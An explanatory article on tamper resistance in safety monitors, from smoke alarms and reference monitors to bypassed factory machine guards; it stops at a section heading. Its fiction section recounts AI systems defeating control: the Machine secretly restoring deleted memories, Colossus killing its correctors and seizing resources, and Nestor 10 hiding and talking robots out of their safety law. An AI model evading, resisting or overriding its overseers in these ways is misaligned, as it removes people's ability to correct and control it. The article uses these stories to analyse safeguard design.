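# Tamper resistance in safety monitors

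## What a safety monitor is and why it must resist tampering

A safety monitor is a device, program or procedure that watches for a dangerous state or act and then warns someone, makes a record or steps in. Examples include a smoke alarm, the interlock that stops a factory machine when a worker opens its guard, and a program that checks every request to open a secret file. The monitored party is the person, machine or organisation whose conduct the monitor checks. The overseer is whoever runs the monitor and has the authority or access to change it. A monitor is tamper-resistant if the people likely to try changing, disabling or deceiving it lack the skill, time or access to do so.

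A smoke alarm is a simple example of most of the problem. In a rented flat, the landlord is the overseer and the tenant is the monitored party, while a homeowner is both. A homeowner who sets off the alarm by burning toast may take the battery out. In 2015, NFPA, the US National Fire Protection Association, examined home fires in which an alarm was present but did not operate. The battery was missing or disconnected in 46 per cent of these failures, and the leading reason for disconnection was nuisance alarms, which sound when there is no real danger. Dead batteries caused another 24 per cent. According to NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, alarms wired to the mains operated in 94 per cent of fires large enough to trigger them, and battery-powered alarms in 81 per cent. This gap overstates the effect of tampering alone, because dead batteries explain part of it and houses with wired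 alarms probably differ in other ways too.

People who own a smoke alarm are evidently not always protected by it. Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms* reports that since 2000 at least 95 per cent of surveyed US homeowners have said they have one, yet alarms were absent from 40 per cent of fatal home fires and failed in a further 17 per cent. Hardly any of the people who removed a battery can have meant to put themselves in danger. They wanted to stop the noise in the kitchen, and the harm came months later.

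### Anderson's three requirements

The standard account of what a monitor needs comes from computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers, for users with different security clearances. The study it commissioned, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), singled out the malicious user as the hard problem. Such a user has a legitimate account and writes a program to get round the machine's controls. Existing defences kept strangers out but did little to stop someone who already had an account.

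The remedy Anderson recommended was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by any program to use a file, a device or another program. It works from a table. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for something that a user might want to reach, and each cell lists the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. If the action is not in the cell, the monitor refuses it. Anderson set three requirements for whatever hardware and software does this job:

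- it must always be invoked, so that no access escapes the check;
- it must be tamperproof;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

If a safety monitor is not tamperproof, a malicious user can edit the table it checks accesses against. The monitor will still check every access, but it will approve whatever the edited table permits. Earlier verification doesn't prevent this, because the engineers verified the version that existed before the user changed it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, wrote that if the mechanism can be altered, either by hand or by a program, nobody can guarantee its integrity or certify the system.

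A monitor that programs can avoid is no better, however well built. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a crude kind of reference monitor. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. A user who could trick the operating system into acting for him could reach everything the check was supposed to protect.

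Calling the whole operating system the monitor would not fix the design. GCOS III had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely, and attackers had already broken into it in several exercises, which showed that it was not tamperproof either.

The monitor must be small so that people can check whether it meets the other two requirements. A huge monitor might be tamperproof and always invoked, but nobody could examine it completely enough to know. The usual test at the time was to hire a "tiger team" to break in, and Anderson reported that no known team had yet failed. He added that a failure would have shown only that those particular people had found nothing. A large program also offers many places to hide a trap door, a piece of code that suspends the controls when someone enters the right input.

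NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still includes the scheme's three requirements, nearly word for word, in the fifth revision of its catalogue of security controls. Irvine's *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* recounts a debate at a 1997 security conference about whether the idea still worked for modern systems. Its defenders won by a large margin. Irvine also says that the concept is an ideal that real systems fall short of.

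The reference monitor concept needs some care outside computing. A reference monitor sits in the path of every act and can refuse it, whereas many safety monitors only sound an alarm or make a recording. For these, "always invoked" has to mean that the monitor covers every dangerous act of the kind it is meant to detect. The larger difference is whom the designers distrust. Anderson was guarding against the user. He relied mainly on vetting for the people who design and maintain the system, who had to hold clearances, be of the highest reliability and write the security code in a controlled environment. His approach therefore required the overseer to be trustworthy, which is the point in dispute for many safety monitors.

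### Resisting, revealing and responding

No physical object is tamperproof against everyone, so engineers who build protected hardware describe it in more modest terms. Weingart's 2000 survey, *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, sorted the designs into categories that people still use.

Tamper-resistant designs follow the example of a bank vault, whose thick steel and strong locks force an attacker to bring tools and spend time. How much resistance is enough depends on the attacker. Makers of cash machines relied on weight until thieves came with towing chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. Another weakness of resistance is that the owner may never discover the tampering if the attacker works neatly and puts back what he removed.

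Tamper-evident designs leave traces of an attack that other people can find. Weingart's examples include white paint that bleeds red when scratched and brittle seals that cannot come off in one piece. These designs don't stop the attack, and Weingart points out that they reveal it only if someone looks for the evidence.

In a tamper-responding design, a sensor detects the intrusion and the device acts, like a burglar alarm. The device can sound an alarm if a guard is near, or erase any secrets it holds if it is isolated. Designers often combine these methods. If a strong case takes several days to break into, for example, a seal over it can reveal the attack to an inspector who arrives before it is finished. The US standard for cryptographic hardware, FIPS 140-3, also combines them. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, level 2 requires tamper evidence, level 3 adds a strong enclosure and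 immediate erasure of unprotected secrets when someone attacks a removable cover or door, and level 4 extends detection and response to the whole enclosure.

Erasing a secret key is a suitable response to tampering for a device that guards one, because losing the key usually harms the owner less than having it stolen. Erasure is a poor response for a safety monitor. A smoke alarm that wiped its own memory when someone opened it would help the tamperer disable it. A safety monitor that detects interference must instead alert a person who will act, or put the machine it watches into a safe state, usually by stopping it.

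Tamper resistance removes the means of tampering, while tamper evidence leaves the means in place but weakens the motive, because the tamperer might be found out. Lampson (1990) argued in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* that such evidence is indispensable because insiders can compromise every computer system. He called accountability a last resort and wanted the recording mechanism itself to be impossible to subvert. Nearly everyone in an informal survey he cited wanted computers to log attempts at invalid actions. However, he saw no demand for a way for system managers to confirm that today's software was the same as yesterday's, which he thought should be a basic requirement.

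### Tampering and authorised change

Tampering means changing, disabling or deceiving a monitor so that it no longer does what people rely on it to do. NIST's glossary entry on *tampering* adds that the act is "intentional but unauthorized". This condition matters because the same physical act can be authorised or unauthorised. A technician might disconnect a sensor to replace it, for example, while a worker might disconnect it to get through a shift. A change is authorised only if the person making it is entitled to do so and follows the procedure laid down for it. An overseer who has the right to change a setting but skips the required second signature has therefore made an unauthorised change.

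Even Anderson's "tamperproof" monitor allowed for authorised change, provided it went through a controlled channel. He expected the table of permissions to change often, so he thought the programs that change it would probably belong inside the protected core of the system.

How well a monitor is protected from tampering depends on who can change its rules. Lampson distinguished mandatory policies, whose rules are fixed or can be changed only by a few administrators, from discretionary ones, in which a resource's owner sets its rules. A household smoke alarm is about as discretionary as a monitor can be. Lampson also described separation of duty, which accountants used long before computers. In a purchasing department, for example, one person approves the order, another the delivery and another the payment, so a fraud needs accomplices.

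In practice, people gradually stop following such procedures. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the sealed computers that banks use to protect customers' PINs. Banks split the master key between two or three custodians so that no one could load it alone. But managers who thought typing was beneath them often gave all the parts to the engineer who came to repair the machine. In one case, a dishonest engineer had managers enter the keys on a laptop that logged every keystroke, although their duties were still formally separated.

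An overseer can follow the procedure exactly and still make the monitor useless, for example by raising an alarm threshold so high that nothing will ever reach it. This isn't tampering in NIST's sense, but the danger is the same. A more useful term here is bypass, which means that the monitor is present but its warning or intervention has no effect, whether or not the change was authorized.

### The argument from motive and means

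A safety monitor matters when its output gets in the way of something a person wants, such as finishing a job on time or hiding a mistake, but this also gives that person a motive to alter it. If they also have the means, because they have the tools or the password or give orders to someone who does, the monitor constrains them only as far as they choose, even though it looks from outside like a limit on their conduct. If a monitor never sounds, records or stops anything that anybody minds about, nobody has a reason to tamper with it, and it makes little difference who could.

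A safety monitor must resist tampering by overseers as well as by the monitored party. A manager under pressure for output may have as much reason to defeat an interlock as the worker at the machine. The monitor must also resist tampering by outsiders, as the 2017 Triton attack on a plant's emergency shutdown system showed.

The first step is a little too strong, because monitors are also valuable to people who simply don't know that they are in danger. A smoke alarm that wakes a sleeping family during a fire doesn't conflict with what they want. But it can warn them only if nobody disabled it earlier, when burnt toast set it off. A monitor that serves someone's interests overall can still annoy him at times, and that is when he is likely to disable it.

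Self-restraint also provides some protection, since many people who could disable a monitor and would gain by it leave it alone. But everyone else has to rely on a restraint they cannot see, and it is likely to be weakest when financial pressure or fear of blame is strongest. Those may well be the situations the monitor was installed for.

### What bypass does to the failure rate

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the share of dangerous events that a working monitor misses. Let b be the share of dangerous events that arrive while the monitor is in bypass. It misses all of those. Of the rest, a share 1 − b, it misses the fraction p. The total share of dangerous events that get past it is therefore

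b + (1 − b)p

In a hypothetical example, a good monitor misses one dangerous event in 200 when it is working (p = 0.005).

| Share of dangerous events during bypass (b) | Total share missed | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.02 | 0.0249 | 1 in 40 |
| 0.20 | 0.204 | 1 in 5 |

With b at 0.02 the monitor is five times worse than its specification, and with b at 0.20 it is about forty times worse. In the second case, improving the device itself does little. Halving p lowers the total from 0.204 to 0.202, while halving b lowers it to about 0.105. A specification sheet normally gives something like p, which is the less important number for a monitor that people often bypass.

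It is tempting to read b off the clock. If a monitor is off for 2 per cent of the time, surely it misses about 2 per cent of the danger? That holds only if danger is no more frequent during bypass than at other times. Let t be the share of time spent in bypass, and suppose that dangerous events come r times as often per hour in bypass as they do otherwise. Then

b = tr / (tr + 1 − t)

When t = 0.02 and r = 1, b is also 0.02. If r rises to a little over 12 and t stays the same, b rises to 0.20. So a monitor that is on 98 per cent of the time can be off during a fifth of the dangerous events.

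The value of r can be large because people switch monitors off when something unusual is going on, such as when they are starting a machine up, tracing a fault or hurrying to make up lost time, and unusual conditions are often dangerous. The cook who disables the alarm, for example, does it while the stove is on. A deliberate tamperer picks the moment, so we learn almost nothing from how long the monitor was off. If he switches it off in order to do what it would have caught, b for his own acts is close to 1, even if the bypass lasts ten minutes in a year. When a technician cuts the power to a machine before working on its sensors, however, r may be below 1 and the bypass does little harm. Records of hours in bypass can't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to look at what was going on during those hours.

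### The repair objection

Someone must be able to open and change a safety monitor, because monitors break, raise false alarms and turn out to have the wrong rules. This is the main objection to preventing bypass with a monitor that nobody can alter. The smoke alarm figures support both sides. Removed batteries accounted for nearly half of the failures, which is a reason to seal the battery in. Dead batteries accounted for a quarter, and replacing one in an ordinary alarm requires opening the compartment. A household that cannot silence a sealed alarm while cooking may take the alarm down.

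Bank hardware had the same problem. In the early machines that *Tamper Resistance* describes, opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that every routine battery change wiped the keys. More sensitive sensors cause more false alarms. Some devices destroy their contents if they get very cold, which is a reasonable defence against one known attack. But aircraft holds can reach −40°C, and the textbook's author has bought such modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived.

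Yet the maintenance engineer has the best opportunity to tamper. The same chapter calls him the "difficult opponent", who could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. A guard can stand beside him but does not understand what he is doing. By about 2000 the better manufacturers had moved the batteries and other serviceable parts outside the protected core and set the core in a solid block of epoxy, so the engineer could do most of his work without touching the core.

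That helps with batteries, but not when the fault is in the core. Irvine recalls that vendors who repaired flaws in the computers of the early 1970s usually introduced new ones, which attackers soon exploited, so a repair is a risk even when everyone involved is honest. Leaving the flaw alone is also a risk. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a programming error in one bank-grade security module that let them load their own firmware, which stayed in place and could extract every secret inside. A manufacturer normally corrects an error like that by loading new firmware. Before designers decide how tightly to seal a monitor, they have to determine whether it can accept the manufacturer's firmware and still keep out an attacker's.

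## Three fictional safeguards: Asimov's robots, the Machine and Colossus

Science fiction writers have imagined some safeguards that their overseers can rewrite and others that nobody can tamper with. This section uses three works as thought experiments: Isaac Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the television series *Person of Interest* (2011 to 2016), and D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became a film in 1970. When an author describes a design carefully, readers can work out what it permits and what it rules out, but not how often it would fail, because the author chooses the outcome and a story in which the safeguard works is harder to sell.

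### The shortened First Law

Asimov's robots have three laws built into their brains. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey orders, and the Third requires it to preserve itself. Earlier laws take precedence over later ones. The First Law is in effect a safety monitor inside the machine it constrains, and no order can switch it off.

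The story, as it appears in Asimov's *I Robot* (1950), takes place on Hyper Base, a research station among the asteroids. Physicists there sometimes have to work briefly in a moderate field of gamma rays. A man could safely stay in one for half an hour, but the nearest robot would run in to drag him out. If the field was weak, the robot succeeded, and work stopped until the staff had cleared all the robots away. If the field was a little stronger, the radiation destroyed the robot's brain on the way, and the base lost an expensive machine.

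When the managers tried arguing, the robots answered that a man who could safely stay in the fields for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour. The managers then strictly ordered the robots to keep out of the fields, but the First Law takes priority over orders. Major-general Kallner, who headed the project, pointed out that the base had had only two accidents, neither fatal. He thought the base had to either do without robots or change the First Law.

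These rescues are nuisance trips, which also lead people in real factories to bypass the safety guards on machines. But the robots had reason to intervene, since they couldn't tell in advance which man would lose track of the time.

The manufacturer, US Robots, built twelve robots for the base with a shorter law: "No robot may harm a human being." They had no duty to prevent harm from other causes. Susan Calvin, the company's chief robot psychologist, learns of this only when one of them goes missing, nine months after the first deliveries. She objects that the company had no right to change the law without a psychologist's approval. If she is right about the rules, the change was unauthorised, even though the government ordered it and the company's top men agreed.

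Her deeper objection is that robots, which are stronger than people and to some extent cleverer, resent taking orders from inferiors. Only the First Law keeps them obedient, she says, so a robot with part of the law missing is unstable. Peter Bogert, the company's mathematician, replies that the law has only been modified, that the robots' stability is lower but still within safe limits, and that nothing has gone wrong so far. He challenges her to name one way an altered robot could hurt somebody.

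Calvin answers with the example of a robot that holds a heavy weight above a man. The robot may let go if it knows it can catch the weight in time, because letting go will then do no harm. Once the weight is falling, the robot can change its mind and not catch it, because gravity is now moving the weight and the shortened law does not require a rescue. The man dies, and the robot has not broken the law at any step. The full law would have required it to catch the weight.

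The falling-weight argument is harder to dismiss than the claim about resentment, which a reader can attribute to Asimov's invented robot psychology. The argument depends only on the wording of the rule and would apply to any machine that followed that wording literally. It also shows that the change went further than the managers needed. They wanted robots that would tolerate people's short exposures to gamma rays, but the change removed the robots' duty to rescue people from any danger.

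A young physicist who is behind schedule curses one of the altered robots, Nestor 10, and tells it to go and lose itself. It hides among 62 ordinary robots of the same model on a cargo ship. The company had left serial numbers off the whole model so that nobody would notice the altered ones, which now makes Nestor 10 hard to identify. Calvin questions all 63 robots, and every one denies having worked at the base.

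Calvin then has a weight fall towards a man in a chair, with a force beam to knock it aside at the last moment. The ordinary robots cannot help jumping forward, and Nestor 10 imitates them. For the next test, she tells the robots that electric cables between them and the man will kill any robot that touches them. She expects only Nestor 10 to stay seated, but none of the 63 robots moves. The night before, one of them had suggested to the rest that a robot that dies on the way saves nobody. Calvin concludes that Nestor 10 is arguing the others out of doing what he cannot do himself. The ordinary robots still have the complete First Law, but his argument has bypassed it in this test.

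Calvin catches Nestor 10 with a trick that depends on the physics the robot learned at the base. By then it regards being found by a human as a disgrace, and it attacks her. The physicist stops it with a burst of gamma rays. Afterwards Kallner agrees to destroy the other altered robots and says the base will make do with normal ones or, if necessary, with none, as it could have done from the start.

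### The Machine and Samaritan

*Person of Interest* is more concerned with the overseer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two programmers, Harold Finch and Nathan Ingram, build the Machine for the US government. It reads camera feeds, phone calls, emails and payments to predict terrorist attacks. In Smithsonian magazine's *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, the series' creator, Jonathan Nolan, says the writers asked themselves how anyone could build such a system and be sure that nobody used it against political rivals. The simplest solution seemed to be a black box that takes in all the information and gives out only the right answers.

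Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine* describes a system that predicts attacks and slips a Social Security number into an FBI or NSA report, with no sign of where the number came from. Investigators have to find out whether it belongs to the attacker or the victim. Officials can't query the Machine about a named person or edit its rules remotely. Finch refused to build in remote access because a hacker could use it, so changes require physical access to the hardware. The Machine repairs and patches itself. At midnight it deletes its memory, except for its core program and the numbers that concern national security, because Finch feared what it might become if it kept learning.

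Samaritan, a rival system, has none of these restrictions. Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company, runs it, and the government accepts it after a leak leads officials to cut their link with the Machine. Samaritan's operators can question it about a named person and send agents after whomever it finds. Outsiders can also tamper with it. Root, a hacker on Finch's side, recruits others to recode seven of its servers so that it doesn't recognise Finch's team under their new identities. Decima's head, John Greer, could give Samaritan orders but chooses not to, and when it first asks for his commands, he asks what its commands are for him.

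The series gives reasons to seal the Machine, but it also shows Finch's seal causing problems. On one occasion the Machine gives the government the number of a man on a passenger plane. Officials assume that the danger is the embarrassment his testimony would cause, but the Machine had predicted that an assassin would crash the plane to kill him. Because the seal prevents officials from asking the Machine what the danger is, they can't clear up the misunderstanding.

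The midnight deletion also wipes the "irrelevant" list, which holds the numbers of people facing ordinary violence such as murder at home. Ingram finds this intolerable, so before the handover he secretly adds a back door that sends him those numbers. Finch discovers it in 2010, fails to delete it, and suspends it instead. About two weeks later Ingram is killed, and when Finch reopens the back door he learns that the Machine had listed Ingram as irrelevant. From then on he uses the back door himself to save people on the list. Finch later judges that the rule he had defended was wrong, and he can work round it only because Ingram had built a way into the sealed system.

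Finch also built in emergency access. After a total crash, the Machine calls a particular payphone and gives whoever answers complete access for 24 hours. Decima plants a virus designed to cause such a crash. Root, who had earlier kidnapped Finch, and Finch's partner, John Reese, receive the access. This repair channel is a sensible answer to the repair objection, but it also gives Finch's enemies a way to try to gain access to the Machine.

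The Machine gets around the memory deletion by setting up a company, under a false human identity, whose employees type its encrypted memories back in after each deletion. Finch's safeguards, which kept people from changing the Machine, did not stop it from changing itself.

The design depends most on Finch having built the right machine before he closed it. He made 43 versions. Person of Interest Wiki reports that one learned to care about people, while the rest tried to escape, to kill him or to kill one another. If he had closed one of the others, the lack of remote access would have prevented anyone from correcting a murderous system. Years later he has to rebuild the Machine from a compressed copy, and it comes back damaged. It has lost its sense of time, mistakes its friends for threats and sends an assassin after Reese. Because Finch left the system open during the rebuilding, he can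 talk to it and show it, case by case, whom the team has saved. He later closes it again.

### Colossus

HiLobrow's *KLAATU YOU (41)* calls *Person of Interest* "essentially *Colossus* fan fiction". In Jones's novel, Colossus is a computer that watches for a nuclear attack on the United States and its allies and controls the missiles that would be used to retaliate. TCM's *The Forbin Project* describes a self-contained system beneath the Rocky Mountains that is supposed to be the ultimate deterrent to war. In the film, it has its own reactor and a radioactive moat. According to Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020), its designer, Charles Forbin, assures the press that Colossus is "its own defense" and that no human being can touch it. In the novel, the president is delighted to hand over the responsibility, but Forbin has doubts.

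Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* finds most of the plot believable but questions whether scientists and engineers would make such a machine impossible to unplug. The objection is fair, but Colossus's designers do have a motive. If Colossus had an off switch, a Soviet agent could look for it, and an enemy could hope that a frightened president would use it. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a humorous guide, makes the point by comparing Colossus with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL came from a space programme and has a fail-safe that lets an astronaut shut down its higher functions, whereas Colossus came from a military programme whose designers worried more about other people than about the machine.

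Soon after it starts, Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a connection. The two governments agree, but become alarmed by how fast the computers exchange information and cut the line. Each computer then launches a missile at the other side's territory. The Americans and Soviets hurry to restore the link. Colossus intercepts the missile bound for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. Sci-fi Interfaces points out that the Soviets were already trying to reconnect and ran out of time.

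Forbin and his colleagues now try to correct their own machine by feeding it a doctored version of a routine test program, meant to overload it. The attempt fails, and Colossus has the programmers responsible shot. The two governments also begin replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes. They speed this up when Colossus, which can launch the missiles but not aim them, orders them to re-aim the weapons. Colossus lets the work go on, then announces that it has been watching and detonates two missiles as punishment, killing thousands. In the novel, it detonates a warhead that the saboteurs have tampered with and fires a missile at Los Angeles.

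Forbin's team are the legitimate makers of Colossus and are trying to fix a serious mistake, but Colossus treats them as saboteurs, just as it would treat Soviet agents. A monitor that refuses every change treats repairers and attackers alike. The distinction between authorised change and tampering has no practical effect if nobody can authorise a change.

Colossus hasn't broken down, either. Its makers built it to prevent war, and at the end it can claim to have done so. Their mistake was to leave things out, such as any limit on the means it could use. An engineer who tested it against its stated purpose before it was sealed might well have passed it. The seal also didn't keep the machine as they had tested it. Colossus merges with Guardian, has people build it a voice and more cameras, and plans a larger successor. Sci-fi Interfaces notes that Forbin's team had done nothing to stop it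 from improving itself or seizing resources. Like Finch, they had locked people out but left the machine free to change.

### Alterable or uncorrectable

The First Law fails at Hyper Base because the managers could alter it. Colossus has the opposite problem, since its makers could not alter it. The Machine mostly works, but only because Finch sealed a good version and because, when his rules proved wrong, there was a back door he had not intended.

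A simple model shows what the choice turns on. Suppose designers get a monitor's rules wrong with probability w. If they leave it alterable, its overseers later correct wrong rules with probability c and spoil right ones with probability s. A sealed monitor ends up with wrong rules with probability w. For an alterable one the probability is

w(1 − c) + (1 − w)s

Sealing is therefore safer only if (1 − w)s is greater than wc. For example, if w = 0.1 and c = 0.8, the sealed monitor is wrong with probability 0.1. If the overseers spoil good rules one time in twenty, the alterable monitor is wrong with probability 0.065, so leaving it alterable is safer. If they spoil them one time in five, that probability rises to 0.20, and sealing is safer. The two monitors are equally safe when s is about 0.09.

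The model treats all wrong rules as equally harmful, which understates the danger of Colossus, since a mistake in a sealed machine with nuclear missiles can last indefinitely. It still shows why the three plots can't settle the matter, because the values of s and w have to come from real monitors. Asimov in effect sets s to 1, and Jones sets w to 1. Finch's 42 failures would put w near 0.98 for a version picked at random, and presumably much lower for the one he chose after years of testing.

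The stories also make the choice starker than it needs to be. Much of what goes wrong at Hyper Base comes from hiding the change. If the robots had carried serial numbers, the staff could have picked out Nestor 10 in minutes. If the company had needed Calvin's signature, someone who understood the danger would have seen the plan. It is less clear that either measure would have kept the First Law intact. The government had offered US Robots a fortune for the altered robots and threatened anti-robot laws if it refused. When Calvin threatens to make the affair public, Kallner tells her she will go to prison. She says she would have resigned had she known, and Bogert tells her it wouldn't have helped.

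## Guards on factory machines that workers and managers bypass

Factory machines provide evidence of how often and why people disable safety monitors. Many have a guard that stops the machine when a worker opens it. The worker is the monitored party and often has the tools to defeat the guard. The manager, as overseer, is supposed to prevent this but also wants the machine to keep producing. Germany's statutory accident insurers, which pay for the resulting injuries, have twice asked safety specialists how common it is for guards to be defeated.

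### How an interlocked guard works

A guard is a door, cover or fence that keeps people away from dangerous moving parts, and an interlock connects a movable guard to the machine's controls. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers interlocks in its standard ISO 14119. The final draft of the current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), describes two main parts of an interlock. The actuator, which may be a shaped metal tongue, a magnet or a radio tag, is attached to the guard, and a position switch on the machine detects it.

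In a common design, closing the guard brings the actuator to the switch, and the switch signals that the machine may run. When a worker opens the guard, the actuator moves away and the switch changes state. This triggers the stop circuit, which brings the machine to a safe state. Some machines take a while to stop, so they also have a lock that keeps the guard shut until the danger has passed.

The controls respond only to the switch and don't detect the guard or a worker's hand, so if someone keeps the switch in its "closed" state, the machine will run with the guard open. ISO calls this defeat. Its definition covers any reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it. Readily available objects include ordinary hand tools and spare actuators.

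A machine with a bypassed interlock can injure someone who expects it to stop. *Dangers of bypassing safety devices*, a warning from the South Australian regulator SafeWork SA, describes a worker who became trapped in a computer-controlled machine and suffered broken ribs. Inspectors found that someone had overridden the interlock on its door with a home-made key.

### Two surveys of German workplaces

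German accident statistics had no category for tampering, so the insurers had to survey people about it. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied metalworking firms. They analysed 940 questionnaires, according to their full report, published by the insurers' federation HVBG (now DGUV). Inspectors and safety specialists filled in about 65 per cent of these, and other people on the insurers' training courses filled in the rest.

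In *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), respondents estimated on average that people had bypassed about 37 per cent of the safeguards on machines, 14 per cent permanently and 23 per cent temporarily. They also blamed tampering for about a quarter of accidents at machines. Safety specialists who worked in the firms gave a lower estimate of bypassed safeguards, at nearly a third.

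IFA, DGUV's research institute, carried out the later survey. It ran from the end of 2019 to the summer of 2022 and covered all industries (Otto, 2022, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*). DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. They estimated on average that 27.2 per cent of machines had a bypassed safeguard.

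| | 2006 study | 2019–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| Questionnaires | 940 | 839 |
| What respondents estimated | Share of safeguards | Share of machines |
| Permanently bypassed | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily bypassed | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The two totals measure different things, so the ten-percentage-point difference between them does not show that bypassing fell. If a workshop has ten machines with four safeguards each, and workers bypass one safeguard on each of four machines, then 40 per cent of the machines have a bypassed safeguard, but only 10 per cent of all the safeguards are bypassed.

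The two studies also cover different mixes of industries. In the later survey, respondents from wood and metal firms estimated that 39.6 per cent of machines had bypassed safeguards, while those from the chemical industry estimated 22.4 per cent. The wood and metal figure is the most comparable to the 2006 study's 37 per cent and is slightly higher, but it counts machines rather than safeguards, so the share of safeguards bypassed could still be lower. IFA also asked about the past ten years, and 57.3 per cent of respondents thought bypassing had become less common, while 18.5 per cent thought it had become more common. This is some evidence of improvement, though it relies on people's memories.

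The evidence for the number of injuries is even weaker. *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, cites the later survey for a figure of about 10,000 injuries a year from tampering. But IFA did not ask for a national total in any of its 16 questions, and Apfeld (2011) had already given 10,000 accidents and eight deaths for 2008 in a talk. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) infers a yearly number from the experts' estimate that tampering causes a quarter of machine accidents, so the 10,000 probably has a similar origin. The insurers recorded about 677,000 machine accidents from 1996 to 2000, and a quarter of those would be more than 30,000 a year, so whoever arrived at 10,000 must have used a later or narrower count of accidents, or a smaller share.

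All these numbers come from opinions. The questionnaire in the 2006 study, which DGUV also hosts, asked what percentage of safeguards were tampered with "in your opinion" and used the same wording for accidents. Nobody inspected a random sample of machines. The researchers considered a complete count, but it would have covered about 133,000 metalworking firms, all of which would have had to let inspectors see their machines as they normally ran.

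Inspectors may underestimate bypassing if workers restore the guards before a visit, or overestimate it if they mostly visit firms with a poor record. IFA recruited its respondents at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and through social media advertisements, which may have attracted people already worried about tampering. Respondents' answers about the share of machines also varied widely, so the results are not precise to a decimal place.

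The estimates are still useful because hundreds of people whose job is to examine machines think that bypassing is common and broadly agree on where it happens. In the later survey, 45.4 per cent said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 14.9 per cent for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. If roughly a quarter of dangerous events occurred during a bypass, the interlock's own reliability would matter little under the failure formula given earlier.

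### Why workers bypass guards

The second part of the 2006 study is better evidence of why people tamper with safeguards, because the researchers could ask the people who used the machines what they gained from it. Inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire for each of 202 machines with bypassed safeguards, together with the operator where possible. They had found the bypasses on routine visits or been told about them by someone at the firm. Because every machine in the sample had been tampered with, the sample can't show how common tampering is. Obvious bypasses were also probably easier to find than changes to software.

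About a quarter mentioned faster work and higher productivity. A similar share wanted to see what the machine was doing, since guards often blocked the view of the tool or workpiece. Just over 9 per cent said that the job was impossible without the bypass. Most of the machines were not old, as 58 per cent dated from 1995 or later. A bypass took 12 minutes to make on average, and about three-quarters of the bypasses needed no special tool or key.

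Of the machines whose guards people had bypassed for automatic running or setting up, 30 to 40 per cent had no safe way to do the task with the guard working. In more than two-thirds of the cases where someone had bypassed a guard for a particular task, such as adjusting a tool, they left it bypassed during automatic running afterwards, when the bypass was no longer needed.

Respondents to the later survey named the same tasks. Asked when people most often defeated safeguards, 63.3 per cent named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1 per cent setting up and adjusting, and 51.1 per cent repair. Workers doing these jobs also have to watch closely and may have their hands near the moving parts.

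Operators tend to underestimate the danger. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors rated the hazard from the bypasses they found at 4.23 on average, and operators rated it at 2.53. The researchers attribute the gap to experience, because a worker who runs a machine a thousand times with its guard bypassed and without an accident comes to believe that he will never have one. More than 80 per cent of the operators did not feel unsafe, and 5 per cent did not know that anyone had tampered with their machine.

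British research on computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools, which cut metal and other materials by following a program, found much the same attitudes. *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* (RR974), a report for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how managers, supervisors and operators regarded defeating interlocks as normal. They did it when setting up, testing a new program, clearing away metal shavings and smoothing rough edges. The study was small and covered small and medium-sized companies, and HSE warns that its findings may not hold for the whole industry.

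Procter's *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* gives more of the workers' reasons. Shavings quickly marked the clear panels, making the work harder to see. Large or awkward workpieces did not fit behind the guard, which made it useless for one-off jobs. Experienced operators believed they could work safely without a guard if they kept their distance and ran the machine slowly, and they thought warning signs were only for apprentices. *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* adds that some people thought the guards were there to protect the manufacturer from legal trouble, a belief that gives an operator little reason to respect the interlock.

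Nuisance trips seem to matter less for machine guards than for smoke alarms. Haghighi and colleagues (2020), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, gave safety practitioners at four companies a list of 72 possible incentives to bypass a guard. The practitioners assessed 37 tasks on 18 machines and never chose the item about unreliable safeguards that disturb the work with false alarms, trips and restarts. But for 17 of the 20 safeguards that workers had already bypassed, the practitioners noted that the job required removing the safeguard because the machine had no suitable operating mode.

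Four companies are too few to be conclusive, and a badly adjusted sensor could certainly drive workers to disable it. But the result suggests that a more accurate sensor would often not help. When a worker opens a gate to adjust a moving part, the interlock correctly detects danger and stops the machine. He bypasses it because he needs the part to move while he adjusts it.

### Managers who know and do nothing

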